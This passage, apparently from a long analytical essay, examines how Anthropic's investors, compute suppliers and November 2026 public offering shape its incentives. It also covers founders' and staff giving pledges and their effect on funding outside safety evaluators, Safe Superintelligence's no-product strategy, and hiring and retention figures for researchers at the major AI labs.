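| 2021 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | $124 million | Early shares |
| 2022 | FTX and Bankman-Fried's colleagues | $580 million | About 8% of the company for FTX |
| 2023–24 | Amazon | $8 billion | A large stake and a major cloud customer |
| From 2023 | Google | More than $2 billion at first | About 14% by early 2025, and a major cloud customer |
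| September 2025 | ICONIQ, Fidelity, Lightspeed | $13 billion | Shares at a valuation of $183 billion |
| February 2026 | GIC, Coatue, D.E. Shaw | $30 billion | Shares at a valuation of $380 billion |
| May 2026 | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia | $65 billion | Shares at a valuation of $965 billion |
| November 2026 | Public investors | $91.6 billion | Shares at $83 |
| November 2026 | Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and four other technology companies | $26.0 billion | Non-voting shares at $83 |

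Anthropic's 2021 and 2022 funding rounds raised about $704 million, less than a third of one per cent of what it had raised by the end of November 2026. Carlsmith cited evidence that early investors believed the company had promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. If so, there is no public evidence that they got the promise in a contract, and Anthropic soon stopped needing their money.

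An investor's motives count for little once the investor has to sell, as happened with FTX's stake in Anthropic. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, FTX's bankruptcy estate sold part of the stake to institutional buyers in 2024 for a reported $884 million, the first of two sales that together raised about $1.3 billion. The estate had to raise money for FTX's creditors and had no duty to find a buyer who cared about AI safety.

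Later investors didn't need to care about the mission either. A fund that bought shares in May 2026 profits only if Anthropic becomes worth more than $965 billion. People who bought at the offer price profit only if its value exceeds about $1.5 trillion, roughly 22 times its annualized revenue for the third quarter of 2026.

Published totals for the company's fundraising differ mainly because people counted at different times. PitchBook (2026) counted $126.8 billion in June, and the investment platform Allocations estimated about $125 billion. Mowshowitz took $141 billion from the October filing, which is the better figure for the period before the public offering. Part of the gap may be money suppliers paid in over the summer.

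Totals for the offering also vary with what they include. The $81.3 billion in most headlines covers the 980 million shares in the base offering. In its closing announcement, Anthropic (2026) reported that the banks had used their option to buy more, which raised the public sale to 1.127 billion shares and $93.5 billion. Existing shareholders received about $2 billion of that, and Anthropic received the other $91.6 billion. Seven technology companies bought a further $26.0 billion of shares in a private sale at the same price. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales after fees. Anthropic therefore raised about 45 per cent of all its funding to date in one week.

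### Suppliers that invest and compete

Amazon invests in Anthropic, rents it computers and develops rival models. It had invested $8 billion by 2024 and has committed up to $33 billion in all, some of which depends on milestones. Anthropic must pay Amazon at least $110.0 billion for computing, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. That is more than three times Amazon's full commitment. Anthropic must also pay Google at least $121.3 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion. It owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as the suppliers deliver it.

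Amazon also profits when Anthropic's valuation rises. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded a gain of $16.8 billion on its stake in the first quarter of 2026. The gain was more than twice what Amazon had invested by 2024.

Google's position is odder, because it owns DeepMind and competes with Anthropic for customers and researchers. Court disclosures from early 2025 indicated that Google had no voting rights in Anthropic, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings. But if Anthropic takes business from DeepMind, Google recovers some of the loss through its Anthropic shares and cloud contracts.

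Suppliers have more influence through contracts than through shares. According to Zinner, their contracts set when Anthropic can draw on promised financing, which deliveries trigger payments, and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Broadcom, for example, provides computing equipment under leases that Rijo puts at $161.2 billion. It also offers Anthropic loans to help with the payments, and in November it bought about $1 billion of the company's shares. As both lessor and lender, Broadcom could make heavy demands if Anthropic ran short of cash. However, Zinner points out that having these rights doesn't mean any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

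The November share sale slightly weakened the suppliers' hold over Anthropic. Google had agreed to provide another $20 billion on certain conditions, and its purchase of about $10 billion in shares counted towards that. The chip company AMD had promised up to $5 billion as Anthropic put its chips to use, and paid $2.5 billion of it early. So nearly half of the $26 billion raised was money that suppliers had already promised, but Anthropic received it without having to meet the conditions.

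SpaceX could do more damage at short notice. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, found two agreements under which Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can end them on 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for the first and March for the second. At the full rate, the payments would equal more than half of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX also owns xAI, so a direct competitor could take away a great deal of Anthropic's computing power before the long-term replacements were ready. Xu worried in 2024 that Amazon, another supplier, might do this. SpaceX has a good reason not to cancel, since it would give up about $37 billion a year.

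Anthropic has reduced the danger by buying compute from several suppliers, and it plans to set up its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). No single cloud company could now shut it down, though Amazon perhaps could have a few years ago.

Suppliers may not need to pressure Anthropic, because they want it to train larger models and serve more customers, and it already plans to do both. A pause in development would cost Anthropic much more than it cost the cloud companies, which would still collect their minimum payments for as long as Anthropic had the cash.

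### The sales that the bills require

Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. That figure comes from the final prospectus and is more current than Mowshowitz's $800 billion, which comes from the first filing. Forlini's total of up to $567 billion also comes from the first filing and probably covers fewer kinds of contract. Some of what Anthropic has arranged may never come due. Cape Fear Advisors found $213.8 billion that depends on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, or that one of the parties can terminate.

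About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue of $67 billion ($16.8 billion for the quarter). Anthropic also has to pay its staff and other costs. Computing and infrastructure took 55 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). To keep to that share, Anthropic would need about $129 billion of revenue over the twelve months (70.7 ÷ 0.55), which would require steady sales growth of about 28 per cent a quarter.

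This is fast for a company of any size, but Anthropic has been growing faster. Its revenue rose by 45 per cent in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considered poor by Anthropic's standards. Its position had been far worse a year earlier. In the first half of 2025, it spent about twice its $1.2 billion revenue on computing.

Anthropic's fixed costs would hurt it if sales fell. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts the company's long commitments with its customers' freedom to leave at any time. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11 per cent in the third quarter, so an 11 per cent fall in revenue would eliminate that profit if its costs stayed the same.

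How much this discourages caution depends on what Anthropic wants to stop. If it delays training a new model, it can use some of the idle chips to serve existing customers and may lose little for several months. If it withdraws a model that people already pay for, it loses that revenue but still has to pay its bills. So the financial pressure is greatest when a model on sale turns out to be dangerous, which is when safety specialists would most need to persuade the company to act.

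The money also gives Anthropic room to be careful. Mowshowitz found that it had $131 billion on hand before the offering. Together with the $117 billion it raised in November, that would cover its bills at next year's rate for about three and a half years without any sales. Anthropic could therefore survive a pause of several months, and if its leaders refused to pause, they could not honestly blame their creditors. But this cash would cover only a little over a quarter of the $900 billion, so the company still needs years of rising sales.

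Mowshowitz thinks the need to attract investors has already affected how Anthropic describes itself. He reads the October filing as mentioning the risk to humanity's existence only briefly and playing down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. In the filing, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it can "close the loop", meaning the recursive self-improvement that worries Engels. Companies write prospectuses with lawsuits in mind, so the tone is weak evidence of how Anthropic would behave in an emergency. The business plan is stronger evidence, because leaders who stopped work on recursive self-improvement would be abandoning the plan they had just used to sell shares.

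It is harder to show that investors have changed any particular decision. In February 2026, before it had raised most of its money, Anthropic removed its promise to halt development. It gave competition as the reason, and there is no public evidence that an investor asked for the change. But Anthropic could not keep competing without investors, so their influence is difficult to separate from that of competition.

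### A lab with nothing to sell

Safe Superintelligence raised money on a promise to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. In September 2024 it announced $1 billion from investors including Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia and DST Global, at a valuation of $5 billion. It raised another $2 billion in 2025. The valuation was then about $32 billion according to the Chinese article *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026), or $30 billion according to other accounts.

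The chipmaker Nvidia invested in Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in July 2026. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) calls the stake substantial. The companies didn't disclose the price, but Bloomberg and the Financial Times reported $5 billion. The Chinese report *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (智东西, 2026) cites PitchBook data showing that SSI had raised $7 billion before this deal. The two known rounds account for only $3 billion, so if PitchBook is right, SSI must have raised the other $4 billion without an announcement. Nvidia's reported $5 billion would bring the total to about $12 billion. A month after the Nvidia deal, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) still gave the total as $7 billion, and probably left out Nvidia's money.

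The company is still tiny. In July, 33 people listed it as their employer on LinkedIn, though that count may miss a few. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) gives Anthropic's staff as 5,300. The company had no revenue and kept its research secret. It planned to use the Nvidia deal to increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months.

Safe Superintelligence has no customers or sales targets, so it can spend an extra year on a safety problem without losing revenue. It also has no product team competing with researchers for chips, and it doesn't have to explain a slow quarter to public shareholders.

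Safe Superintelligence still has to persuade investors to fund it. Nvidia decided to invest after getting a rare look at its secret research, and Sutskever said publicly that the company had work worth scaling up. Because it has no sales, investors will want to see research progress, and a lab that needs more money every year or two has a reason to speed that progress up. Nvidia also had its own motive, since the deal moved Safe Superintelligence from relying mainly on Google's chips to using Nvidia's. The lab now depends partly on a supplier that invests in it, much as Anthropic does.

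Safe Superintelligence also gives up a great deal of computing power. According to reported figures, all the money it has ever raised would pay Anthropic's computing bill for about two months. Sutskever thinks this gap matters less than it seems because he believes making today's kind of model larger brings diminishing returns and a different way of learning is needed. If he is wrong, Safe Superintelligence will fall too far behind to influence how other companies build the most capable models.

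Selling nothing also deprives the company of information about safety. Millions of customers find faults that a few dozen researchers would miss, and a company that releases a series of models can correct faults in a weak model before it builds a strong one. If superintelligence is the company's first product, nobody outside the company will have experience with its systems. Until then, it has no customers whose habits it can change and no published precautions for rivals to copy.

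The plan may already be changing. In late August, Globes reported that the company could be about to unveil its first AI product, a language model. Showing the model to the public would let outsiders test it and would change the original idea little, but selling it would bring in the customers and sales targets that the founders had wanted to avoid.

### What Anthropic's people have promised to give away

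Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give 80 per cent of their shares in the company to philanthropy. Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that they hold about 1.69 billion shares together, or about 240 million each. At the offer price of $83, each founder's pledge is worth about $16 billion (240 million × 0.8 × $83), and all seven total $112 billion. Sataua's lower figure of nearly $80 billion used the share price from the last private round.

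About half of Anthropic's employees have also pledged shares. The company adds three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each share pledged by newer staff. In October it created the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund and put 846.8 million shares into it.

| Source | Shares | Value at $83 | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | About 1.35 billion | $112 billion | Each founder, who can withdraw the pledge |
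| Public Benefit Fund | 846.8 million | $70 billion | Anthropic's board, for now |
| Employees' pledges | About 240 million | $20 billion | Employees |
| Company's match | About 560 million | $46 billion | Anthropic's matching programme |

The last two rows are based on a TechCrunch estimate at $95 a share, quoted by Canelakes (2026) in *'Voluntary, revocable'* and converted here to the offer price. The four rows total about $248 billion. Each $1 change in the share price changes this total by about $3 billion, and the price varied by more than $30 in the first three days of trading.

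Nobody publishes a reliable total for what universities, charities and governments spend on AI safety. Estimates for 2024 from people in the field mostly fell between $100 million and $200 million, and spending has probably grown since. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5 per cent of their assets each year, and at that rate $248 billion would produce about $12.4 billion a year. If spending on AI safety has reached $500 million a year, donors could double it with 4 per cent of that payout.

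Most of the money may never go to AI safety, however. The founders' pledges are the largest and least certain part of it. The October filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. Amodei has explained the pledge mainly as a response to inequality, warning of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". The founders would keep their control even if they gave generously, because each can part with 98 per cent of the shares held at the offering and still help decide the founders' vote.

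The Fund is separate from the founders' pledges and already holds its shares, which came from the company, but Anthropic owns the Fund. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which discloses that the site is built with Claude, compares the October announcement with the filing. It notes that Anthropic's board will decide how to distribute the money until the board approves another arrangement, and that the company may sell the shares. The board can add up to 2 per cent of the company to the Fund each time the share price rises by half, starting from the offer price. For the first addition, the price would have to close above $124.50 on at least 90 of 120 trading days.

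Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the Fund might make large donations to charities or pay groups of people directly, such as workers who lose out to AI. It does not propose grants for outside safety research. It describes Anthropic's own safety research as having "both a public benefit component and for-profit value", and gives this as the reason for keeping such work inside the company. Outside evaluators rarely have much for-profit value, so the Fund would be a natural source of money for them, but Anthropic has not said that the Fund will support them.

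Anthropic's other recent gifts support the same conclusion. It has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to a fellowship that helps charities use AI, and $50 million to charities around San Francisco. It has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, but that is political spending. The company says it won't use the Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

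Anthropic's employees are the most likely source of money for safety research, because many of them joined the company out of concern about AI. Token Runner found in the filing that matching their gifts cost the company $541 million in 2025. But they care about many other causes, and charities that work on global poverty and animal welfare are preparing for their donations too.

### Whether outside groups should take the money

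An organisation such as METR has to be willing to publish findings that hurt Anthropic. If most of its budget came from people whose wealth was in Anthropic's shares, a damaging report could lower the value of its next grant. Even if no donor threatened it, the director would know who paid the salaries and might soften a sentence or examine a different company first. These donors could also affect which groups exist, since people who made their fortunes building Claude will probably give more readily to research on making models safe than to campaigns against building them.

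Pollard reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. This removes a private reason to favour the company. But they have not disclosed which non-profit holds the shares, so outsiders cannot tell which grants depend on Anthropic's success.

When the exchange FTX failed, groups that had relied on Bankman-Fried's promises lost the money he had promised with almost no notice. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity that researches wild animal welfare, told Pollard that effective altruists had since learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. He expects mid-sized donors to matter a good deal.

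Anthropic's employees could be such donors. If half of the 5,300 take part, there would be more than 2,500 donors. They disagree about which causes matter and probably about their employer, so a group that offends one can approach another. Many outside safety groups now depend on a single large funder, Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive says he does not expect it to be overwhelmingly dominant as new money arrives. The new money would make the field more independent in this respect. It would also make it easier for people to leave the labs, because a charity with more donors can pay higher salaries and rent more computers.

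However, all these donors hold the same shares. If the price crashed, they would all have less to give at once, much as FTX's grantees all lost their funding together, though Anthropic's shares are unlikely to become worthless overnight. Donors can largely remove this risk by selling early and giving the cash. A charity that receives ten years of funding in one payment, and keeps it in other investments, has no reason to worry about Anthropic's share price or its donors' feelings. A promise of yearly gifts in Anthropic shares would give it reason to worry about both.

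The risk also depends on what an organisation does. A university group that studies how models learn can take money from Anthropic's staff with little danger, because other researchers can check its results. An evaluator that judges whether Anthropic's precautions are adequate should probably refuse the money, or take it only through a body that the donors do not control. There are few such evaluators, and they cost little compared with the sums on offer, so governments and unconnected donors could afford to fund them. The money is likely to do the field more good than harm, provided that Anthropic's evaluators get their funding elsewhere.

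The pledges may also affect Anthropic. A founder who intends to give away $16 billion can see a higher share price as helping the poor or the sick, and a pause that lowers it as hurting them. People who would be ashamed to hurry a release for their own profit might find it easier to do so for charity. There is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic has reasoned this way, but the pledges make it harder to treat generosity as proof that money does not influence the company's leaders.

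The size and timing of the donations are also uncertain. Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Money placed in a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor recommends grants, can stay there for years because no law sets a minimum yearly payout. The historian Benjamin Soskis said that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe". Many of Anthropic's employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November.

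## What draws researchers to a lab and keeps them there

Anthropic's listing made many of its employees rich on paper. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* what the new wealth would do to the company. A lab that keeps people mainly through money may lose them once it has paid out, so the answer matters to anyone with a view on where safety specialists should work. The published hiring figures cover researchers and engineers in general, not safety specialists.

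### Why a high hiring ratio does not show loyalty

The fullest recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British data company. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes Zeki's August 2026 analysis of 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Zeki left out managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff, and it may have missed other people because it used only public information. Its main measure is the arrivals-to-departures ratio, the number of people a company hires in a period divided by the number who leave.

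| Company | Hires per departure | Period | Yearly growth in these jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 | 97% |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 | Not given |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 | Third quarter of 2026 | 27% |

DeepMind's ratio had been about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. Its latest figure is for a later quarter than the other three, and that quarter had not ended when Zeki compiled the data, so the ranking is approximate. Of the people who left DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI.

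A company that grows quickly will have a high ratio of hires to departures even if its people leave as often as anyone else's. The ratio therefore does not show that Anthropic's staff are eleven times as loyal as DeepMind's. Suppose two companies each start the year with 100 researchers and each lose 10, so that researchers at both are equally likely to leave. One grows by 152 per cent, so it has to hire 162 people, 152 to grow and 10 to replace those who left. That is about 16 hires per departure. The other grows by 27 per cent and hires 37 people, or about 4 per departure.

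The ratio equals 1 + *g*/*d*, where *g* is the year's growth and *d* is departures, both as a share of the staff at the start of the year. Dividing growth by the ratio minus one therefore gives a rough estimate of departures from Zeki's figures. Anthropic would have lost about 7 per cent of its starting staff in a year (152 ÷ 21) and OpenAI about 21 per cent (97 ÷ 4.7). The estimates are rough because the growth rates appear to be averages since 2022, while the ratios are for 2025 alone. They still suggest that Anthropic loses a smaller share of its staff than OpenAI, and that growth explains only part of the difference between their ratios.

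Even the 7 per cent figure probably overstates how well Anthropic keeps its researchers. At the end of the year in the example, at least 152 of the fast-growing company's 252 researchers have been there for less than a year. People seldom quit a job they have just started, especially if they have not yet received any shares, so a company made up mostly of new staff will have few departures for a while, whatever they think of it.

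DeepMind's fall from 12 to 2 is similarly ambiguous, because the ratio depends on hiring as well as departures. A company that loses ten people a year has a ratio of 12 if it hires 120 and 2 if it hires 20. DeepMind was hiring less than its rivals by the end of 2025, which alone would have lowered its ratio. Departures probably rose too, since current and former staff told Nolan that morale was sinking and rivals were making aggressive offers.

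DeepMind hires about two people for each one who leaves. At that rate, it would gain specialists in language models and in systems that combine text with images or sound, although Zeki's article reports a net loss of them. These specialists made up 19.2 per cent of leavers and 15.6 per cent of joiners, so 100 departures would include about 19 of them and 200 arrivals about 31. Their share of DeepMind's staff would fall slightly.

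Zeki also found that 13 of the 29 people named as authors on DeepMind's 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, have since left the company. That is about 11 per cent a year, close to the roughly 9 per cent that SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm, gives for engineers at large technology companies. However, the count gives all 13 departures equal weight, including that of Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for the work.

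### The 8 to 1 figure and the retention rate

Anthropic's reputation for attracting and keeping researchers owes much to SignalFire (2025), which found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. The data on the labs came from LinkedIn profiles and covered 2023 and 2024. SignalFire's 2026 report does not update the ratios, so they describe only that earlier period.

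Differences in size can distort this kind of ratio. If one lab has 4,000 engineers and another has 500, and 1 per cent of each moves to the other, 40 people go one way and 5 the other, a ratio of 8 to 1, even though engineers at both labs are equally likely to switch. SignalFire does not say whether it adjusted for size, though it concedes that DeepMind's larger and longer-serving staff made some of the imbalance likely. OpenAI was larger than Anthropic in those years but probably not eight times larger, so engineers do seem to have preferred Anthropic, though by a smaller margin than 8 to 1.

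The same report gives retention rates, which are more useful because they follow people from the date of hiring, so growth does not inflate them. After two years, Anthropic still employed 80 per cent of the people it had hired, compared with 78 per cent at DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. If people leave at a steady rate, these figures imply annual losses of about 11 per cent at Anthropic and about 18 per cent at OpenAI. The 10 per cent loss in the worked example is therefore realistic.

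The gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is too small to mean much. Anthropic was still a small company in early 2023, and only people hired by about then could have completed two years. If there were 200 of them, the gap would have closed if four had decided differently about whether to stay. These figures suggest that Anthropic and DeepMind kept people about equally well, and that both did better than OpenAI. The figures predate most of the departures that Nolan describes.

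A better way to measure loyalty would be to count how many researchers hired in the same year for similar jobs remained after two years and after four, excluding anyone the company dismissed. The share of researchers who turned down a serious offer from a rival, along with how much money they gave up by staying, would be better still. Companies know some of this about their own staff, but no frontier lab publishes it.

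### Pay and shares

In the summer of 2025, Meta, which had fallen behind in AI, made some of the largest pay offers any company has ever made to employees. The best known went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab. 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, puts it at up to $1.5 billion. That figure depended on the highest possible bonuses and an exceptional rise in Meta's share price, and Meta disputed the Journal's description at the time. Tulloch refused the offer, then joined Meta a few months later for an undisclosed sum.

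Money may have drawn Tulloch to Meta, but he left in September 2026, after about a year. Albergotti (2026) reports in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that he had delayed his departure until the company launched its new models and its assistant, Muse. His reasons for leaving are not public.

Amodei refused to match Meta's offers. He said on the *Big Technology* podcast in mid-2025 that Anthropic set pay by level and would not bargain with individuals, because someone Zuckerberg happened to pick did not deserve ten times the pay of an equally skilled colleague. He also said many of his staff had turned Meta down and Anthropic had lost fewer people than other companies. He had an obvious interest in saying so, though SignalFire's and Zeki's figures are consistent with it.

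Anthropic's pay is high despite the policy. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that compensation cost an average of $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 million a year. This average covers salespeople and recruiters as well as researchers, so it does not show what a researcher earns. Much of the compensation is presumably shares, which companies normally record at their value on the day they grant them. If the share price has risen since, employees have gained more than the accounts show.

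Anthropic's valuation grew about eightfold between September 2025 and the offering, so an employee who turned down a large sum from Meta in 2025 may have ended up richer by staying. Nobody could have been sure of that at the time, so the refusals are still some evidence of attachment to Anthropic. But an employee who believed in the company's mission and one who only thought its shares were undervalued would both have turned the money down.

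By 2026 Amodei seems to have been less confident about why people came. A source told Axios that he had expressed concern about recruits who join for the money rather than the mission. This account is second-hand, but the worry makes sense. At the growth rate Zeki reports, most of Anthropic's researchers at any time have arrived within the past year, and the most recent joined when a stock market listing was widely expected.

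Shares in a company that is about to list are particularly attractive. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* pointed out in June that a listing could let employees sell shares they had earned but could not easily cash in. DeepMind staff told Nolan that such shares were one reason colleagues left for OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepMind cannot offer anything similar, because Google's parent company listed long ago and is already so large that its shares are unlikely to rise eightfold in a year. Anthropic has now lost some of this advantage, while OpenAI, which has yet to list, still has it.

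Researchers also have a reason to want the money soon. Some told Axios they expect AI systems to automate more of their work, which would weaken their bargaining power. A financial adviser to newly rich technology workers said that even clients with a lot of stock often ask what would happen if their good fortune ended. A researcher with this fear might take the highest offer now and still care about safety. It is hard to separate the two motives in one person, and harder still in a table of departures.

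### Computing power, publication and mission

Researchers also say they want computing power, influence over what a company builds, and freedom to pursue their own technical approach. A shortage of computing power can drive people away from a small lab, but having plenty does not guarantee that they stay. Google designs its own AI chips and has more computing power than almost anyone, yet DeepMind, its AI lab, still loses researchers to companies that rent chips from Google. The amount researchers can use for their own experiments probably matters more than the company's total, and a large company with popular products may have little to spare.

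Limits on publishing help explain why people leave DeepMind. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had made its internal review stricter and could hold back some sensitive papers for six months. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that DeepMind's figures worsened at the same time as the rules tightened. One former engineer described a broader change, saying that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

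Restrictions on publishing at DeepMind do not explain why researchers leave for OpenAI or Anthropic, which also keep their best training methods secret and sell products. A researcher who wanted to publish freely about language models would do better at a university. The restrictions better explain the move of someone like Carlini, who mainly wanted to publish on models' flaws.

Some researchers can get real influence only by starting a company. In August 2026 Jeff Dean left Google with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to found a start-up called Discovery Loop. Hurd said that research-minded people who set up on their own often bring friends with them. The same happens when a senior person joins a rival. After Jumper went to Anthropic, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had also worked on AlphaFold, soon followed. A lab that loses one admired researcher therefore risks losing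 others on the team to the same employer.

Mission is the motive safety-founded labs talk about most, and the best evidence that it motivates researchers comes from those who gave something up. Coxon, who had joined Anthropic for its caution, gave up his shares when he left. His case also shows a weakness of relying on mission to keep people. When a company weakens a promise, researchers who joined because of that promise have much more reason to leave than those who joined for the pay.

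When Anthropic's employees can sell their shares, their decisions to stay or leave will be a little easier to interpret. Someone who has become rich and keeps working there is less likely to be doing it for money. But leaving wouldn't show that someone had been there for money, since they may be going to a charity or an outside evaluator that they couldn't previously afford to work for.

### Contracts and lawsuits

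Shares keep people at a lab mainly through vesting, the schedule on which an employee comes to own them. Technology companies commonly spread a grant over four years, and anyone who leaves early forfeits the rest. Suppose a researcher receives shares worth $4 million on this schedule and the price rises fivefold in the first year. The grant is now worth $20 million, but the researcher owns only a quarter of it and would lose $15 million by leaving, which a rival would have to make up. Anthropic's shares rose more than fivefold between September 2025 and the listing, so the company could keep its longer-serving staff without raising anyone's pay. The incentive to stay is much weaker for recent recruits, who received their shares at a high price, and it would weaken for everyone if the price fell.

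Competition for recruits is leading companies to loosen these vesting schedules. Kahn and Goldman (2026) report in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that Google and Meta have given some AI researchers shares that vest unusually fast, sometimes letting them cash out within months. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had dropped a rule that made new employees wait six months for their first shares. Fast vesting makes an offer more attractive, but it leaves employees with less financial reason to stay once their shares have vested.

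The temporary limit on share sales by Anthropic's staff delays their money without requiring them to stay, because employees usually keep vested shares after leaving. Such limits can matter more in a private company, where employees may be able to sell only when the company arranges a sale. OpenAI used to reserve the right to exclude former employees from these sales, which could have left them unable to sell valuable shares.

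Location also affects how easily researchers can move. British courts will enforce a non-compete clause, which bars someone from joining a rival for a set time, if it goes no further than is reasonable to protect the employer's business. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind used such clauses for some staff in London, and that the most senior could have to wait a year on full pay before joining a competitor. Long notice periods also delay moves. If methods improve as fast as Amodei estimates, much of what a researcher knew on leaving would be out of date after a year's wait.

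OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in California, which makes nearly all non-compete clauses void. A researcher in San Francisco can therefore leave one lab and start at another the next day. British and Californian figures are hard to compare because some researchers who have resigned from DeepMind may still list it as their employer while they wait out a non-compete, so public data would record their departures late.

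Some contracts have restricted what people could say after leaving. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and threatened to cancel their vested shares if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After Vox reported the terms, OpenAI dropped them, released most former employees from the promise and did not cancel their shares. Anthropic has also abandoned its non-disparagement agreements. Such terms do little to keep people in their jobs, but they make it harder to learn why people left, so the silence of someone who left either company before mid-2024 is weak evidence that they were content.

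Companies that cannot forbid staff to join a rival sometimes sue over confidential information instead. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, and Axios reports that Apple is suing OpenAI. Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates. xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of hiring away employees to obtain trade secrets, which OpenAI denied. Such lawsuits may make recruiters more careful about what they ask in interviews, but they have not stopped the hiring.

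AI labs spend heavily on recruitment. SignalFire found that recruiting and human resources account for 9.2 per cent of staff at six AI labs, a higher share than at large technology companies. The labs could not lawfully agree not to recruit one another's staff. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million in 2015 to settle claims that they had made such agreements.

### How young labs fare

Thinking Machines Lab had well-known founders, including Murati, and in July 2025 it raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. Within a year, four of its six co-founders had left.

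| Co-founder | Left | Went to | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | Late 2025 | Meta | Left in September 2026 |
| Barret Zoph | January 2026 | OpenAI | Joined Google in August 2026 |
| Luke Metz | January 2026 | OpenAI | Joined Meta in August 2026 |
| Lilian Weng | July 2026 | OpenAI | Leads a research team there |

According to 虎嗅网's *翁荔被爆重返OpenAI，24小时前，刚因身体原因从Thinking Machines Lab离职* (2026), 13 of Thinking Machines Lab's 42 founding staff had left by the end of July 2026, about seventeen months after the launch. At that pace, about 59 per cent would remain after two years, somewhat less than SignalFire's figure of 64 per cent for Meta. If the 42 include all six co-founders, two-thirds of the co-founders had left, compared with a quarter of the others. Rivals presumably made their best offers to the best-known people.

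Money was probably the main reason for the January departures. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the staff told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise", and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages" to people who returned. A young lab can give its founders shares that might become worth billions, but it cannot afford million-dollar salaries for many people, and its shares are riskier than those of OpenAI or Anthropic. The same researcher suggested that OpenAI also wanted to hurt Thinking Machines' fundraising, since investors dislike it when a founding team breaks up. This is an outsider's speculation, but hiring a rival's founders would make it harder for the rival to raise money whatever the motive.

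Kahn and Goldman mention two other problems. Young labs may struggle to buy enough chips, because the big labs are more important customers for chipmakers. Thinking Machines had also released only one product by January, a tool for adapting existing models called Tinker, and some of its employees had been frustrated that they did not know what the company planned to build. OpenAI put the three people who returned in January under its head of applications rather than its head of research, which may mean they wanted to work on products.

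Weng, by contrast, stepped down from Thinking Machines because of stress and illness, according to *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026). She told colleagues that she could not keep up the pace a start-up demanded, and hoped not to be a co-founder in her next job. She had previously been responsible for safety systems at OpenAI, where she now leads a team whose work includes recursive self-improvement. A large lab can offer researchers a hard problem to work on without a founder's other responsibilities, such as raising money.

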